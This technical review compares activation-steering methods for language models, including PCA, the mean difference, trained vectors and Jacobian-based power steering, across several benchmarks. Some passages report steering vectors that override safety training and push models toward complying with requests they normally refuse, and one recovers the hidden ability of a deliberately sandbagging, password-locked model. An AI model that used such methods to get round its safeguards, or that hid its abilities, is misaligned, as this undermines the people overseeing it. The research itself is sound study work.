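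CCS's stronger effect came with some loss of quality. People rated its responses as less fluent than the unsteered ones on 33% of the instructions and less relevant on 41%. Its advantage on AxBench also shrank when responses had to meet a quality threshold. With no threshold, CCS raised the score by 404% over the unsteered model, averaged over the three models, compared with 193% for PCA and 143% for the mean difference. When both fluency and relevance had to reach 1.6 out of 2, only 11 concepts remained on which every method qualified, and the gains on those were 91% for CCS, 87% for PCA and 48% for the mean difference.

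Prompting still beat CCS on AxBench by 0.19 points on each of the three models. The prompt was a single short, untuned instruction to focus on the concept. CCS did better in the other three domains, though only by 86.3 to 85.8 on Qwen's personality test. The same kind of prompt lowered Gemma's TruthfulQA score from 79.5 to 71.9, so a better prompt might have changed that result.

CCS also did well in long conversations. In tests with Qwen on five AxBench concepts, with 30 conversations per method, the share of replies that were fluent and showed the concept fell over 20 turns from 93% to 80% for CCS and from 91% to 71% for a system prompt given once at the start. This measure doesn't cover whether replies answer the question, which steering tends to make less likely.

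Of the two simple baselines, the mean difference scored higher than PCA in this test, the reverse of the same model's results on the full set of 50 concepts. The mean difference started at 36% and fell to 10% as the model began to repeat itself. PCA started at 9% and fell to 4%, although all the model's replies were fluent, so the PCA vector had little effect on the text.

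## Results on behaviour and language-control benchmarks

In AxBench-style tests, steering must add a topic or a kind of text to an answer. Steering can also change a model's manner, the language it writes in, or how often it refuses or invents facts. PCA usually does worse than the mean difference on these tasks too, with some exceptions in safety tests.

### Behaviours at three levels of detail

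*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced SteerEval, a benchmark covering personality, sentiment and language features, which are ways of phrasing things, such as repeating a point. Each domain has three levels of detail. The first sets a general goal, such as sounding enthusiastic. The second adds a manner of pursuing it, such as celebratory emphasis, and the third requires a particular word, such as "hooray".

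Each level of each domain has eight concepts. Each concept has 70 contrast pairs for training, 5 for validation and 30 for testing, and the two answers in a pair differ in as few words as possible. The researchers took most settings from AxBench, so their PCA is probably positive-only PCA, which does not use the pairing. They steered at one layer per model and used the five validation examples to choose the steering strength for each concept. RePS, the trained method in the comparison, learns a steering vector from the pairs with an objective that favours the positive answers over the negative ones.

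GPT-4.1 mini rated each response from 0 to 4 on concept, instruction and fluency, and the score is the harmonic mean of these ratings. The table shows the average score across the three domains and three models (Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B).

| Method | General goal | Manner | Particular word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, without examples | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| RePS | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |
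| Mean difference | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| PCA | 1.68 | 1.49 | 0.09 |
| Unsteered | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |

At the first two levels, PCA performed better than the unsteered model but worse than the mean difference in all 18 combinations of model, domain and level. It also did more damage than the mean difference while having a smaller effect. When the researchers steered Gemma towards a manner of expressing personality, PCA raised the concept rating from 0.79 to 1.51 and lowered the instruction rating from 3.90 to 2.52. The mean difference raised the concept rating to 3.17 and lowered the instruction rating only to 3.38.

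The mean difference and RePS perform almost equally at these two levels. RePS is ahead by 0.10 at the first and behind by 0.05 at the second, so training brought no clear benefit there.

Neither PCA nor the mean difference could make the models use a particular word. For 23 of Gemma's 24 word-level concepts, the search over PCA's steering strength selected 1, the lowest value selected for any concept, presumably because stronger steering didn't help. A fixed vector can make a model use a chosen word to some extent, since RePS also adds a single vector at one layer and scored 1.31. If the matrix has one row per token, as on AxBench, a single word affects very few rows, which may be why simple averages miss it.

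### Answering in another language

*CLaS-Bench* (Gurgurov, Al Ghussin et al., 2026) tests whether steering can make a model answer in a different language from the question. The benchmark has 70 open-ended questions in each of 32 languages, and the model answers all 2,240 versions for every target language. The score is the harmonic mean of two percentages: the share of answers in the right language and their average relevance. A separate classifier identifies the language, and Qwen3-8B judges relevance.

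The PCA baseline doesn't use a fixed steering vector. For each language, Gurgurov and colleagues found the top 20 principal components of activations from texts in that language alone. During generation, they projected the current activation onto these components and pushed it further in the resulting direction. If the columns of V are the components, then

u = VVᵀh

h′ = h + αu/‖u‖

The method strengthens whatever the activation already contains along the components, so different tokens can move in opposite directions. With a single component along the first axis and α = 1, it would move the activation (4, 1) to (5, 1) and the activation (−4, 1) to (−5, 1). The calculation does not contrast the target language with any other.

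Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), another baseline, multiplies the difference between the class averages by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix W:

v = W⁻¹(m⁺ − m⁻)

This produces the noise-cancelling detector from the earlier example, in which a probe detects well but steers badly. LAPE changes individual neurons that respond mainly to one language. One SAE baseline computes the mean difference using SAE features instead of raw activations.

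The researchers used a sweep to choose one layer and one strength for each method and model. The first three result columns are for Llama-3.1-8B, and the last is for Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model.

| Method | Right language | Relevance | Score, Llama | Score, Aya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 83.5 | 85.5 | 84.5 | 83.1 |
| LAPE | 80.2 | 80.0 | 80.1 | 84.2 |
| Prompting, in English | 54.8 | 88.5 | 67.7 | 90.2 |
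| Linear probe | 34.0 | 85.2 | 48.6 | 15.0 |
| Mean difference of SAE features | 29.5 | 74.3 | 42.3 | – |
| LDA | 13.9 | 79.3 | 23.6 | 11.1 |
| PCA | 48.6 | 8.9 | 15.1 | 7.1 |

PCA came last on both models, for opposite reasons. On Llama, its best setting was strong steering at layer 4, which produced the right language about half the time but ruined the text. When asked in Spanish how to cope with stress and steered towards German, the model introduced a list of effective methods in German but gave "2023" as the first. On Aya, the answers were relevant, but only 3.7% were in the target language. About 3.1% of the questions were already in that language, so PCA had almost no effect.

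PCA also used only 500,000 tokens per language, while the mean difference used 10 million. The smaller sample is unlikely to explain the result, because it still provides more than 100 tokens for each dimension of Llama's activations.

The mean difference did badly on some languages that are rare in training data. On Llama it scored 8.5 for Tibetan and 15.6 for Maltese, compared with 33.5 and 68.7 for prompting. Prompting failed mainly when the target was English. When asked to respond in English, Llama answered in the language of the question and scored 7.1, while the mean difference scored 95.9. The mean difference's lead over prompting therefore depends on the model and the choice of languages.

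### Translating into an unnamed language

In the main test of *LangFIR*, the model has to translate an English sentence into "a target language" that the prompt doesn't name, so only the steering can determine which language it uses. The score multiplies the share of outputs in the right language by BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference translation.

The PCA baseline again projects activations onto components computed from the target language alone. The researchers tuned the layer, strength and number of components (1 to 32) on validation sentences in four of the twelve languages. The paper's own method starts with the SAE features that are active in nearly all the target-language sentences, discards those that are also active on random strings of tokens, and builds a vector from the rest, usually fewer than five features.

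| Method | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 22.2 | 35.5 | 34.7 |
| LangFIR | 15.5 | 26.6 | 23.4 |
| Mean difference | 15.3 | 23.9 | 22.2 |
| Mean difference of SAE features | 14.7 | 23.2 | 4.7 |
| LDA | 2.0 | 15.2 | 22.7 |
| PCA | 1.6 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Unsteered | 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

PCA scored lowest of the eight steering methods on every model, at most 1.4 points above no steering. Tuning chose 8 or 16 components in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset, but the extra components didn't lift PCA above the other methods. The PCA baseline of Xenos and colleagues also used up to 32 components and did much better, probably because it filters a difference between class averages rather than the activation itself.

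LangFIR's lead of 0.2 points on the smallest model is too small to be meaningful. On Llama it beat the mean difference by 1.2 points on average, but the results varied widely between languages. LangFIR scored 4.5 for Vietnamese, compared with 19.7 for the mean difference, and 2.7 for Dutch, compared with 23.7. Its more dependable advantage is that it needs text only in the target language, while the mean difference also needs text in the source language.

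LDA's results varied considerably between models. It scored slightly higher than the mean difference on Llama here, but close to zero on the smallest Gemma model.

The researchers also gave the models an English passage and a question about it, and measured how well the answer matched a reference answer in one of five other languages. PCA ranked fifth of the eight steering methods on two models and last on the third, and its average score of 12.6 was below the 13.2 of the unsteered models. Steering with the mean difference averaged 18.9, and LangFIR averaged 19.4. Prompting scored only 10.8, because the models nearly always still answered in English after a long English passage.

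### Safety behaviours and their side effects

PCA and LAT had their best results in a set of safety tests. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three models to refuse harmful requests less often, to hallucinate less (make fewer statements that contradict the given text or have no basis) and to show less social bias. They then measured how each change affected the model's other behaviours.

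Their five methods differ in how they use a vector as well as in how they compute it. DIM computes a mean difference but doesn't add it. If v has length one, DIM removes the part of each activation that lies along v:

h′ = h − vvᵀh

ACE does nearly the same, but shifts that part to its typical value in the negative examples instead of to zero. CAA adds a mean difference at one layer to the tokens after the instruction. PCA adds the top component of the contrastive activations at one layer to all tokens. For refusal, this is presumably pooled PCA, because the harmful and harmless prompts don't come in pairs. LAT computes its direction from random pairs and adds it at several layers.

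Siu and colleagues tried steering at a range of layers, with whole-number strengths from −3 to 3, and kept the setting that did best on validation data. They rejected any setting that changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary instructions too much.

Effectiveness is the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closes, so raising a score from 60% to 70% counts as 25%. Entanglement is how much everything else typically changes, for better or worse. It is the square root of the average squared change, so changes of 0, 0 and 12 percentage points give about 7. The table shows effectiveness divided by entanglement for each task on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

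| Task and model | ACE | DIM | CAA | PCA | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, Gemma | 5.96 | – | 0.00 | −0.25 | −0.73 |
| Refusal, Llama | 7.91 | 6.70 | 0.90 | 0.54 | −0.29 |
| Refusal, Qwen | 9.68 | 4.62 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Hallucination, Gemma | −0.96 | −0.66 | 0.04 | −0.79 | −0.31 |
| Hallucination, Llama | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 1.76 | 0.20 |
| Hallucination, Qwen | 1.20 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
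| Bias, Gemma | 2.00 | 5.22 | −0.41 | 1.77 | 7.05 |
| Bias, Llama | 4.19 | 5.61 | 4.26 | 2.13 | 1.42 |
| Bias, Qwen | 2.15 | 6.88 | −0.05 | 5.31 | 8.37 |

For refusal, how the researchers applied the vector mattered more than how they computed it. The two methods that remove a direction did far better than the three that add one, and adding a mean difference worked barely better than adding a principal component. PCA's poor result is therefore weak evidence about the quality of its direction.

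The limit on strength may also have made PCA less effective on Gemma. In *LangFIR*, the best strengths for added vectors of length one were between 2.5 and 10 on Llama but 100 or more on the Gemma 3 models. If the PCA vectors in these safety tests also had length one, a strength of 3 may have been too low for Gemma-2-2B.

PCA had the best ratio for hallucination on Llama. Both PCA and CAA raised Llama's accuracy on factual questions by roughly half. As a side effect, PCA made the model more faithful to texts it was given, while CAA made it less faithful. LAT had the best ratio for bias on Gemma and Qwen, and the worst on Llama. The bias results are less impressive than these rankings suggest, because no method closed as much as 20% of the gap, and a weak method can get a high ratio by changing little else.

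Steering had some large side effects. Across all methods, social behaviours such as avoiding flattery worsened by up to 76%, and suppressing refusals often made moral judgements worse, by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination moved one model's political answers 25% to the right and another's 28% to the left. Reasoning ability hardly changed, so a researcher who checks only reasoning after steering a model would miss most of these side effects.

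### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with fully masked or scrambled text and refines all positions together over many steps, instead of writing from left to right. *Steering Without Breaking* compares steering methods on four such models. MDLM and SEDD have 124 million parameters each, LLaDA has 8 billion and DREAM has 7 billion. The goals were positive sentiment, sport as the topic, and a more formal or informal style.

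The PCA vector is the top component of activations from both classes. The texts include unpaired film reviews and news stories, so this is probably pooled PCA. For every method, the researchers tried strengths from 1 to 20 with 200 texts each. They kept the strength with the greatest effect that met limits on text quality, but exempted the PCA, probe and mean-difference vectors from one of these limits on the two small models.

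The table gives a classifier's average confidence that the text has the target attribute, followed by a language model's fluency rating from 1 to 5.

| Method | MDLM | SEDD | LLaDA | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, same strength at every step | 89.5 / 2.06 | 97.7 / 2.00 | 95.0 / 2.56 | 99.5 / 2.05 |
| Mean difference | 69.9 / 1.34 | 97.1 / 2.12 | 52.8 / 3.41 | 95.5 / 2.96 |
| Linear probe | 80.2 / 1.21 | 92.5 / 1.86 | 44.9 / 3.55 | 90.0 / 2.79 |
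| PCA | 26.4 / 1.39 | 41.0 / 2.25 | 41.7 / 3.54 | 45.0 / 2.84 |
| Unsteered | 34.2 / 2.32 | 33.4 / 2.23 | 35.1 / 3.56 | 30.8 / 3.75 |

PCA had the weakest effect on every model. On MDLM, it made the text much less fluent and the target attribute less common than without steering. On DREAM, it reduced fluency nearly as much as the probe did but raised confidence by only 14 percentage points, compared with 59 for the probe.

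The SAE had the strongest effect on all four models, but its lead over the mean difference was large only on MDLM and LLaDA. On SEDD and DREAM, the mean difference came within a few points of the SAE and produced more fluent text, so it was arguably the better choice.

The paper mainly proposes varying the SAE's steering over time. On MDLM, for example, half of a text's topic has formed after 2% of the steps, while half of its sentiment has formed after 23%. DREAM's fluency rose from 2.05 to 2.21, with confidence nearly unchanged, when the steering was applied mainly while the attribute was forming. This is still well below the 2.96 reached with the mean difference. The researchers didn't try the schedule with the mean difference.

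### Where PCA came first, in the middle and last

The next table ranks PCA and LAT among the steering methods in each test, leaving out prompting.

| Test | Version | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| SteerEval, first two levels | probably positive-only PCA | last of 3 |
| *CLaS-Bench* | projection onto 20 components of the target language | last on both models |
| *LangFIR*, translation | projection onto 1 to 32 components of the target language | last of 8 on all three models |
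| *LangFIR*, questions | the same | fifth of 8 on two models, last on one |
| *SteeringSafety*, refusal | top component of both classes | third of 4 on Gemma, fourth of 5 on the others |
| *SteeringSafety*, hallucination | top component of both classes | first on Llama, third on Qwen, fourth on Gemma |
| *SteeringSafety*, bias | top component of both classes | third on Qwen, fourth on the others |
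| *SteeringSafety*, bias | LAT | first on Gemma and Qwen, last on Llama |
| *Steering Without Breaking* | probably pooled PCA | last on all four models |

The summary tables for these benchmarks give average scores without margins of error, so close scores don't show which method is better. This applies to the mean difference and RePS, to the mean difference and LangFIR on the smallest Gemma, and to PCA and the probe on LLaDA. PCA and the probe are 3.2 points apart on LLaDA, a gap that sampling alone could produce with about 600 texts per method. The SteeringSafety ratios are even less certain, because a small change in a small denominator can reorder the methods. PCA's deficits on SteerEval, on the language tests and on three of the diffusion models are much too large to be noise.

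Only versions that use both classes came first, even when the versions that use only texts with the target had many components. However, the diffusion results show that using both classes isn't enough.

The task seems to matter as well. PCA and LAT did best at reducing hallucination and bias, where the model mostly has to choose a different short answer from those it could already give. They did worst when steering had to change the language, topic or manner of the whole text. The EasySteer result with Llama, where PCA beat the mean difference on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, fits this pattern. Im and Li's results on seven multiple-choice behaviours don't fit it, and neither does PCA's win on switching from English to Chinese in *Steering the Language Axis*.

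## Finding steering directions without example texts

The methods so far all start from texts that show the target concept or behaviour. Those that use PCA also rank directions by variance, which is a poor guide to how much a direction affects the output. Another method applies SVD to the way a model's later layers respond to a small change in an earlier one. It needs a prompt to run the model on, but no labels or examples of a behaviour. It ranks directions by how strongly they affect the later layers, and the researcher then has to find out what each one does.

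### The Jacobian between two layers

Suppose one runs a model on a prompt, adds a small vector θ at an early layer (the source), and records how the activation at a later layer (the target) changes. If the push is small enough, the change is close to

Jθ

The matrix J is the Jacobian from the source to the target. Each entry gives the rate at which one target entry changes as one source entry grows. Take this invented example with two entries at each layer:

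| | Source entry 1 | Source entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Target entry 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Target entry 2 | −1 | 1 |

A push of length one along the first source entry changes the target by (2, −1), and a push of the same length along the second changes it by (2, 1). Both changes have length 2.24. Splitting the push equally between the two entries, as (0.71, 0.71), changes the target by (2.83, 0), which has length 2.83.

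No other push of length one has a larger effect. The squared length of the change is vᵀJᵀJv, so the best v is the leading eigenvector of JᵀJ, which is the top right singular vector of J. Here JᵀJ has rows (5, 3) and (3, 5). Its leading eigenvector points along (1, 1) and has eigenvalue 8, so the change has length √8, or about 2.83. A push of length one along the second singular vector, which points along (1, −1), has half the effect.

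The search for pushes with a large effect began with MELBO, from *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (Mack, 2024). MELBO uses gradient-based training to find a vector of fixed length at an early layer that changes a later layer as much as possible, and it needs only one prompt. It trains the vector at its full steering length, so it does not assume that the later layer responds linearly, but training takes between 100 and 1,000 steps. As the length shrinks towards zero, the solution approaches the right singular vector of the Jacobian J with the largest singular value.

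### The power steering procedure

*Power Steering* (Ayyub, 2026) takes this linear shortcut. The push is the same at every token of the prompt, and the response covers all the tokens at the target layer. For a 60-token prompt and activations with 5,120 entries, as in Qwen3-14B, J would have about 1.6 billion entries. Power iteration finds its top singular vector without building the matrix. It starts from a random v and repeats

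v ← JᵀJv / ‖JᵀJv‖

In the example, which starts from (1, 0), the vector is 14 degrees from the right answer after one step, 3.6 degrees after two and 0.9 degrees after three. Each step multiplies the ratio of the unwanted part to the wanted part by the square of the second singular value divided by the first, which is a quarter here, so convergence is slow when the two singular values are nearly equal.

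Each step computes Jv and then multiplies the result by Jᵀ. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a neural network, gives Jᵀu for any vector u. The scalar vᵀJᵀu is linear in u, so differentiating it with respect to u gives Jv.

To find several directions at once, Ayyub starts with a block of random perpendicular vectors and repeatedly applies JᵀJ to each. On its own, this would turn them all towards the top singular vector, so after each step the procedure makes them perpendicular again by subtracting from each vector its overlap with the ones before it. A small final calculation then finds the individual singular vectors within the space these vectors span. The process converged in under five iterations and used about as much compute as 15 forward passes per pair of layers. Finding the top 12 directions for every pair of layers in Qwen3-8B took about half an hour on eight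 A100 GPUs.

Choosing the steering strength took more care than finding the directions. With a fixed length of 10, vectors at early layers made the text incoherent and vectors at late layers had little effect, because the layers' outputs differ in length by a factor of about 50. Setting the length to 0.35 times that of the residual stream gave more even results across layers.

### What the vectors changed

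The clearest success was in arithmetic. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model without chat training, was given a few solved examples and then a problem such as "a=5+6, b=2+7, what is a*b?". It usually copied the pattern of the examples and guessed, with about 6% accuracy. Ayyub searched all 378 pairs of layers, and the best vector raised accuracy to 90% by making the model work through the steps. The next table gives the model's accuracy with this vector and one other on further problems.

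| Problems | Best vector | Other vector | Unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like those in the search | 80.0% | 82.5% | 7.5% |
| Sums of two-digit numbers | 71.2% | 68.8% | 0.0% |
| With three variables | 85.0% | 90.0% | 6.2% |
| Several operations in a row | 83.8% | 90.0% | 11.2% |
| Word problems, easy | 94.4% | 94.4% | 96.0% |
| Word problems, hard | 68.0% | 54.0% | 79.0% |

The vectors generalize well beyond the prompts used to find them, but only to problems in this format. The model already gets 97.5% of direct multiplications right, so the vectors aren't giving it the ability to do arithmetic. On hard word problems, where the unsteered model does well, both vectors make performance worse, although weaker steering might have avoided this.

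A second test compared power steering with MELBO and the mean difference on Qwen3-14B, using 60 multiple-choice questions about corrigibility and 60 about survival instinct. Power steering and MELBO each produced 12 vectors from one prompt, while the mean difference used 150 prompts. Power steering did about as well as MELBO, and both moved the answers more than the mean difference did. But with every method, the model still favored, on many questions, the answer it was being steered away from.

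This comparison favours the two methods that need no labels, because Ayyub picked the best of their 12 vectors by its effect on the test questions, while the mean difference had only one candidate. One advantage of the mean difference was that the model always gave a clear answer, whereas strong steering with the other methods often prevented one. This advantage is hard to interpret because the mean difference was applied at layer 22 and the others at layer 7, with strengths from the same range, so its steering may have been weaker relative to the activations.

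Power steering worked best where the model was already close to choosing between two behaviours, or had an ability it wasn't using. On stories, role-play and code, it mostly changed style and formatting. Like Mack, Ayyub found that several directions could each override a model's safety training.

### The linear version against nonlinear ones

*Deep Causal Transcoding* (Mack, 2024) tests directly whether the linear approximation is good enough. The method describes the response of the target layer to a push θ as a sum of simple units:

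Σ αₗ σ(vₗᵀθ) uₗ

Each unit measures how much of the direction vₗ the push contains, passes this number through a fixed function σ, and moves the target activation along uₗ. The vectors vₗ are the candidate steering vectors. When σ(x) = x and all directions are at right angles, the best fit is the SVD of the Jacobian. The two nonlinear versions use σ(x) = x² and σ(x) = eˣ − 1.

SVD can mix two directions that aren't perpendicular, as it can with a matrix of activations. The nonlinear versions can recover them separately. The exponential version also distinguishes a direction from its opposite, because eˣ − 1 is 6.4 at x = 2 but only −0.9 at x = −2.

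Mack compared the versions on Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, with layer 10 as the source and layer 20 as the target. The prompts were requests that chat models normally refuse, and each vector's score was how much it raised "Sure" over "Sorry" as the start of the reply. Each method produced 512 vectors from 2 to 16 prompts. SVD and the quadratic version don't determine a direction's sign, so each supplied 256 directions, used with both signs. Mack picked the best vector using the first 32 prompts, which included those used to find the vectors, and tested it on the last 100. Mack repeated this for ten random orderings of the data.

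The exponential version scored highest at every sample size, the quadratic version beat the linear ones, and the SVD of the full Jacobian scored lowest. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025), which uses deep causal transcoding as a baseline, also prefers the exponential version.

A cruder linear version did better than the exact one. It projects the target layer onto 32 random directions, then takes the SVD of the resulting smaller Jacobian. Mack concludes that forcing the directions to be perpendicular hurts performance. That can't be the whole explanation, because the cruder version's steering vectors are also perpendicular to one another.

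The two linear methods decompose different matrices, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with power steering's draw against MELBO. Mack averages the response over tokens and prompts before taking the SVD, while single-prompt power steering keeps the tokens separate. Suppose a push along one axis moves one token by 3 and another by −3, and a push along a second axis moves both by 2. The average responses are 0 and 2, so averaging favours the second axis. With the tokens kept separate, the total lengths are 4.2 and 2.8, which favours the first. The nonlinear methods, models and behaviours also differed.

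The linear version saves little computation if it uses the full Jacobian, which takes 4,096 backward passes for this model, compared with 5,120 to fit 512 exponential units. It needs much less computation only with shortcuts such as power iteration or the random projection, which return few directions. Mack suggests trying the projected version first to find one prominent behaviour, and the exponential version to list as many behaviours as possible.

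The exponential version also recovered part of a hidden ability. The test used a mathematics model trained to answer like a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. The model solved 65% of test problems with the password and 3% without it. The best steering vector, found from eight questions and chosen using a validation set of 32, raised the score without the password to 23%.

### From small pushes to steering strength

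The Jacobian gives the slope of the response at zero, but steering uses large pushes. For a unit with response eˣ − 1, the slope at zero is 1. A push of 0.1 then produces 0.105, close to the linear prediction, but a push of 2 produces 6.4 instead of 2. Mack chooses a strength at which the linear prediction has started to fail, by lengthening random pushes until the prediction error reaches a set value, on the theory that much of a model's useful computation takes place where its response is nonlinear.

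Some evidence suggests that the slope remains informative. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) compared the Jacobians of single layers of Gemma-2-2B across prompts. On a scale where 1 means the dominant output directions match, unrelated prompts scored about 0.8 in early and late layers. In the middle layers, unrelated prompts scored lower, and prompts about the same topic scored about 0.5. The Jacobians in power steering span many layers, including the middle ones, so differences between prompts can accumulate more.

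*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tests this more directly by steering 19 models towards individual words with vectors from an averaged Jacobian. The pushes were strong enough that, in 18 of the models, the chosen word became the top candidate out of 1,500 for at least 92% of the words tried. The linear theory also predicts how each push should change the probability of every other word. The predicted and measured changes had an average rank correlation of 0.70, compared with at most 0.04 when the researchers shuffled the words. So at this strength the Jacobian still gives roughly the right order of effects, even if it gets their sizes wrong. However, these vectors were built for particular words, and singular vectors may behave less predictably.

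### Giving the directions a meaning

A singular vector comes without a label, and its sign is arbitrary. The simplest way to learn what it does is to steer with it in both directions and read the generated text, but this is slow when every pair of layers yields 12 vectors. Ayyub therefore generated text only for vectors that changed the next-token probabilities by more than a threshold. This saved work, but the filter was unreliable because some large changes affected only the formatting or inserted one meaningless token before an otherwise normal reply. Ayyub also tried only one sign of each vector, so the search may have missed useful directions.

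Singular vectors can sometimes be decoded into words. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) gave Qwen 3 8B the text "The bridge out of Marin is the" and decoded the top singular vectors of a modified Jacobian. The decoded words included "highway", "exit" and "Golden", which fit the Golden Gate Bridge.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a more systematic way to find labels. The lens averages the Jacobian to the final layer over 1,000 prompts and multiplies the result by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores. Each row of the product is a direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to say a particular token. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) interprets a direction by listing the tokens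 whose rows have the highest and lowest dot products with it. However, the lens gives noisy readings in about the first third of a model, where power steering found its arithmetic and corrigibility vectors.

### When a large effect is incoherent

The directions with the largest effects may also be the least dependable. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, looked for directions along which the probability of a desired first token curves most sharply as the steering vector changes. The main term in their calculation is the average over prompts of

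JᵀBJ

where J is now the Jacobian to the token scores and B depends on the current token probabilities. Their "sharp" directions are therefore close relatives of the top right singular vectors.

The experiment covered three models, four behaviours and three layers, for a total of 36 combinations. In each, the steering vector was only the part of the mean difference that lay in the 15 sharpest directions. The undesired token scored higher than the desired one on 53 to 100% of the inputs, depending on the combination. This is weak evidence of a consistent reversal, because random directions had rates of 60 to 86% in most combinations, and only 17 of the 36 sharp vectors exceeded 86%.

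Azizi and colleagues found stronger evidence by removing the sharp part. That part made up only 1 to 5% of the mean difference's squared length, yet the text was better without it in all 25 of their generation tests. In one test of positive sentiment on Mistral, the score rose from 0.67 to 0.97. On one task, steering along the sharp part alone at high strength made 70 to 100% of the output incoherent. These results suggest that the top singular vector is a poor choice unless tests show that it works. They don't rule out power steering, which tries many directions and keeps the few that work.

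Averaging the Jacobian before the SVD could remove some of the erratic directions. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the effect of a direction on the averaged Jacobian is a product of three factors: the average size of its effect, its consistency across later tokens, and its consistency across contexts. A direction whose effects are large but point a different way each time therefore scores low. But the averaged Jacobian may not resemble any of the individual ones, and its singular vectors can differ greatly from those for a single prompt. In the corrigibility test, power steering did no better with the summed Jacobians of 32 prompts than with the Jacobian of one.

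Principal components affect a model's behavior, but they are not the most influential directions. In Azizi and colleagues' tests, the 15 sharpest directions overlapped with the top 15 principal components about as little as two random sets would. Ostrow and colleagues measured effects on the final layer in four models and found that principal components had much larger effects than random directions. In Qwen3-14B, from about the sixth component onwards, these effects were as large as those of the averaged Jacobian's own directions, but less consistent.

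## Why simple baselines are hard to beat, and what does beat them

Prompting and trained vectors often beat the mean difference, but many other methods improve on it only slightly despite being more complex. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and recent experiments allow a fairly direct test of most of them.

### When a concept is close to a constant shift

If a concept acts as a constant shift, a more flexible method can improve little on the mean difference. Im and Li's theorem supports this explanation, but it is about distances between activations, and the best shift for changing the output could be different.

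Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, looked for a better one by varying the direction continuously. Their vectors are

v = (W + λI)⁻¹(m⁺ − m⁻)

scaled to length one, where W is the within-class covariance matrix and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives something close to LDA, the noise-cancelling detector, and a very large λ gives the mean difference. They measure λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. Suppose that the mean difference is (2, 2) and W is diag(1, 9), so that τ is 5. The second entry of v is then 11% of the first at λ = 0, 43% at λ = τ and 86% at λ = 10τ.

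They steered Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B towards truthful answers and positive sentiment. They chose each direction's strength to change the models' next-token predictions on unrelated Wikipedia sentences by the same amount, so no direction could steer better just by disturbing the model more. Directions near λ = τ were the best detectors, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. The best steering directions were much closer to the mean difference, with λ between 10τ and 316τ.

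For truthfulness, no direction beat the mean difference by more than 9.6%. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had 27 to 56% more effect. But the gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma, and shrank in Qwen, when Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for detection and steering.

The constant-shift explanation therefore holds up fairly well for methods that use only averages and covariances, but it fails for trained vectors. ReFT-r1 also steers with one fixed vector, and on AxBench it scored more than twice as high as the mean difference, so a better constant shift existed than the one computed from average activations.

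### Few examples and thousands of dimensions

A covariance matrix for activations with 4,096 entries contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers, while the mean difference contains 4,096. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated matrix has no inverse, so Sadeghi and Becker add λI to it.

An experiment in Braun's thesis illustrates how easily a flexible method can fit noise. LDA completely separated 500 positive from 500 negative activations, even on datasets where the two classes overlapped along the mean difference. This isn't evidence that LDA found a better direction, because Braun measured the separation on the same activations used to fit LDA, and a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, even with random labels.

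Averages stabilize with much less data. On most of Braun's 36 datasets, the mean difference from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the one from 500 pairs, and 150 pairs were enough for 0.95. These figures are slightly too high because the smaller samples were part of the larger one. Many of the thesis's results first appeared in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), which found that vectors from 5 to 30 examples varied widely, while those from 200 to 500 were nearly identical.

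Scarce data is a good explanation for failures with a few dozen examples, and it agrees with the earlier small-sample formulas. But more data doesn't help a method with the wrong objective. PCA came last on *CLaS-Bench* even though it had more than 100 tokens per dimension.

### The limits of one fixed vector

If the right change depends on the input, all methods that add one fixed vector have the same upper limit on performance, however they compute the vector.

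Braun's experiments measure how often a fixed vector fails. They steer Llama 2-7B-Chat at layer 13 on 36 multiple-choice datasets about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants. Each mean difference is computed from 250 pairs and tested on 500 questions by measuring the change in the model's preference for the target answer over the other one. Steering strengthened this preference on average but weakened it on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset.

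Two properties of the training activations predicted which datasets would be reliable. One is agreement, the average cosine between each pair difference and the mean difference. The other is class separation along the mean difference,

d′ = (gap between the two class averages) / (typical standard deviation within a class)

If the averages are at −1 and 1 and the standard deviation is 0.65, d′ is about 3.1. Datasets with higher agreement or higher d′ had significantly larger effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

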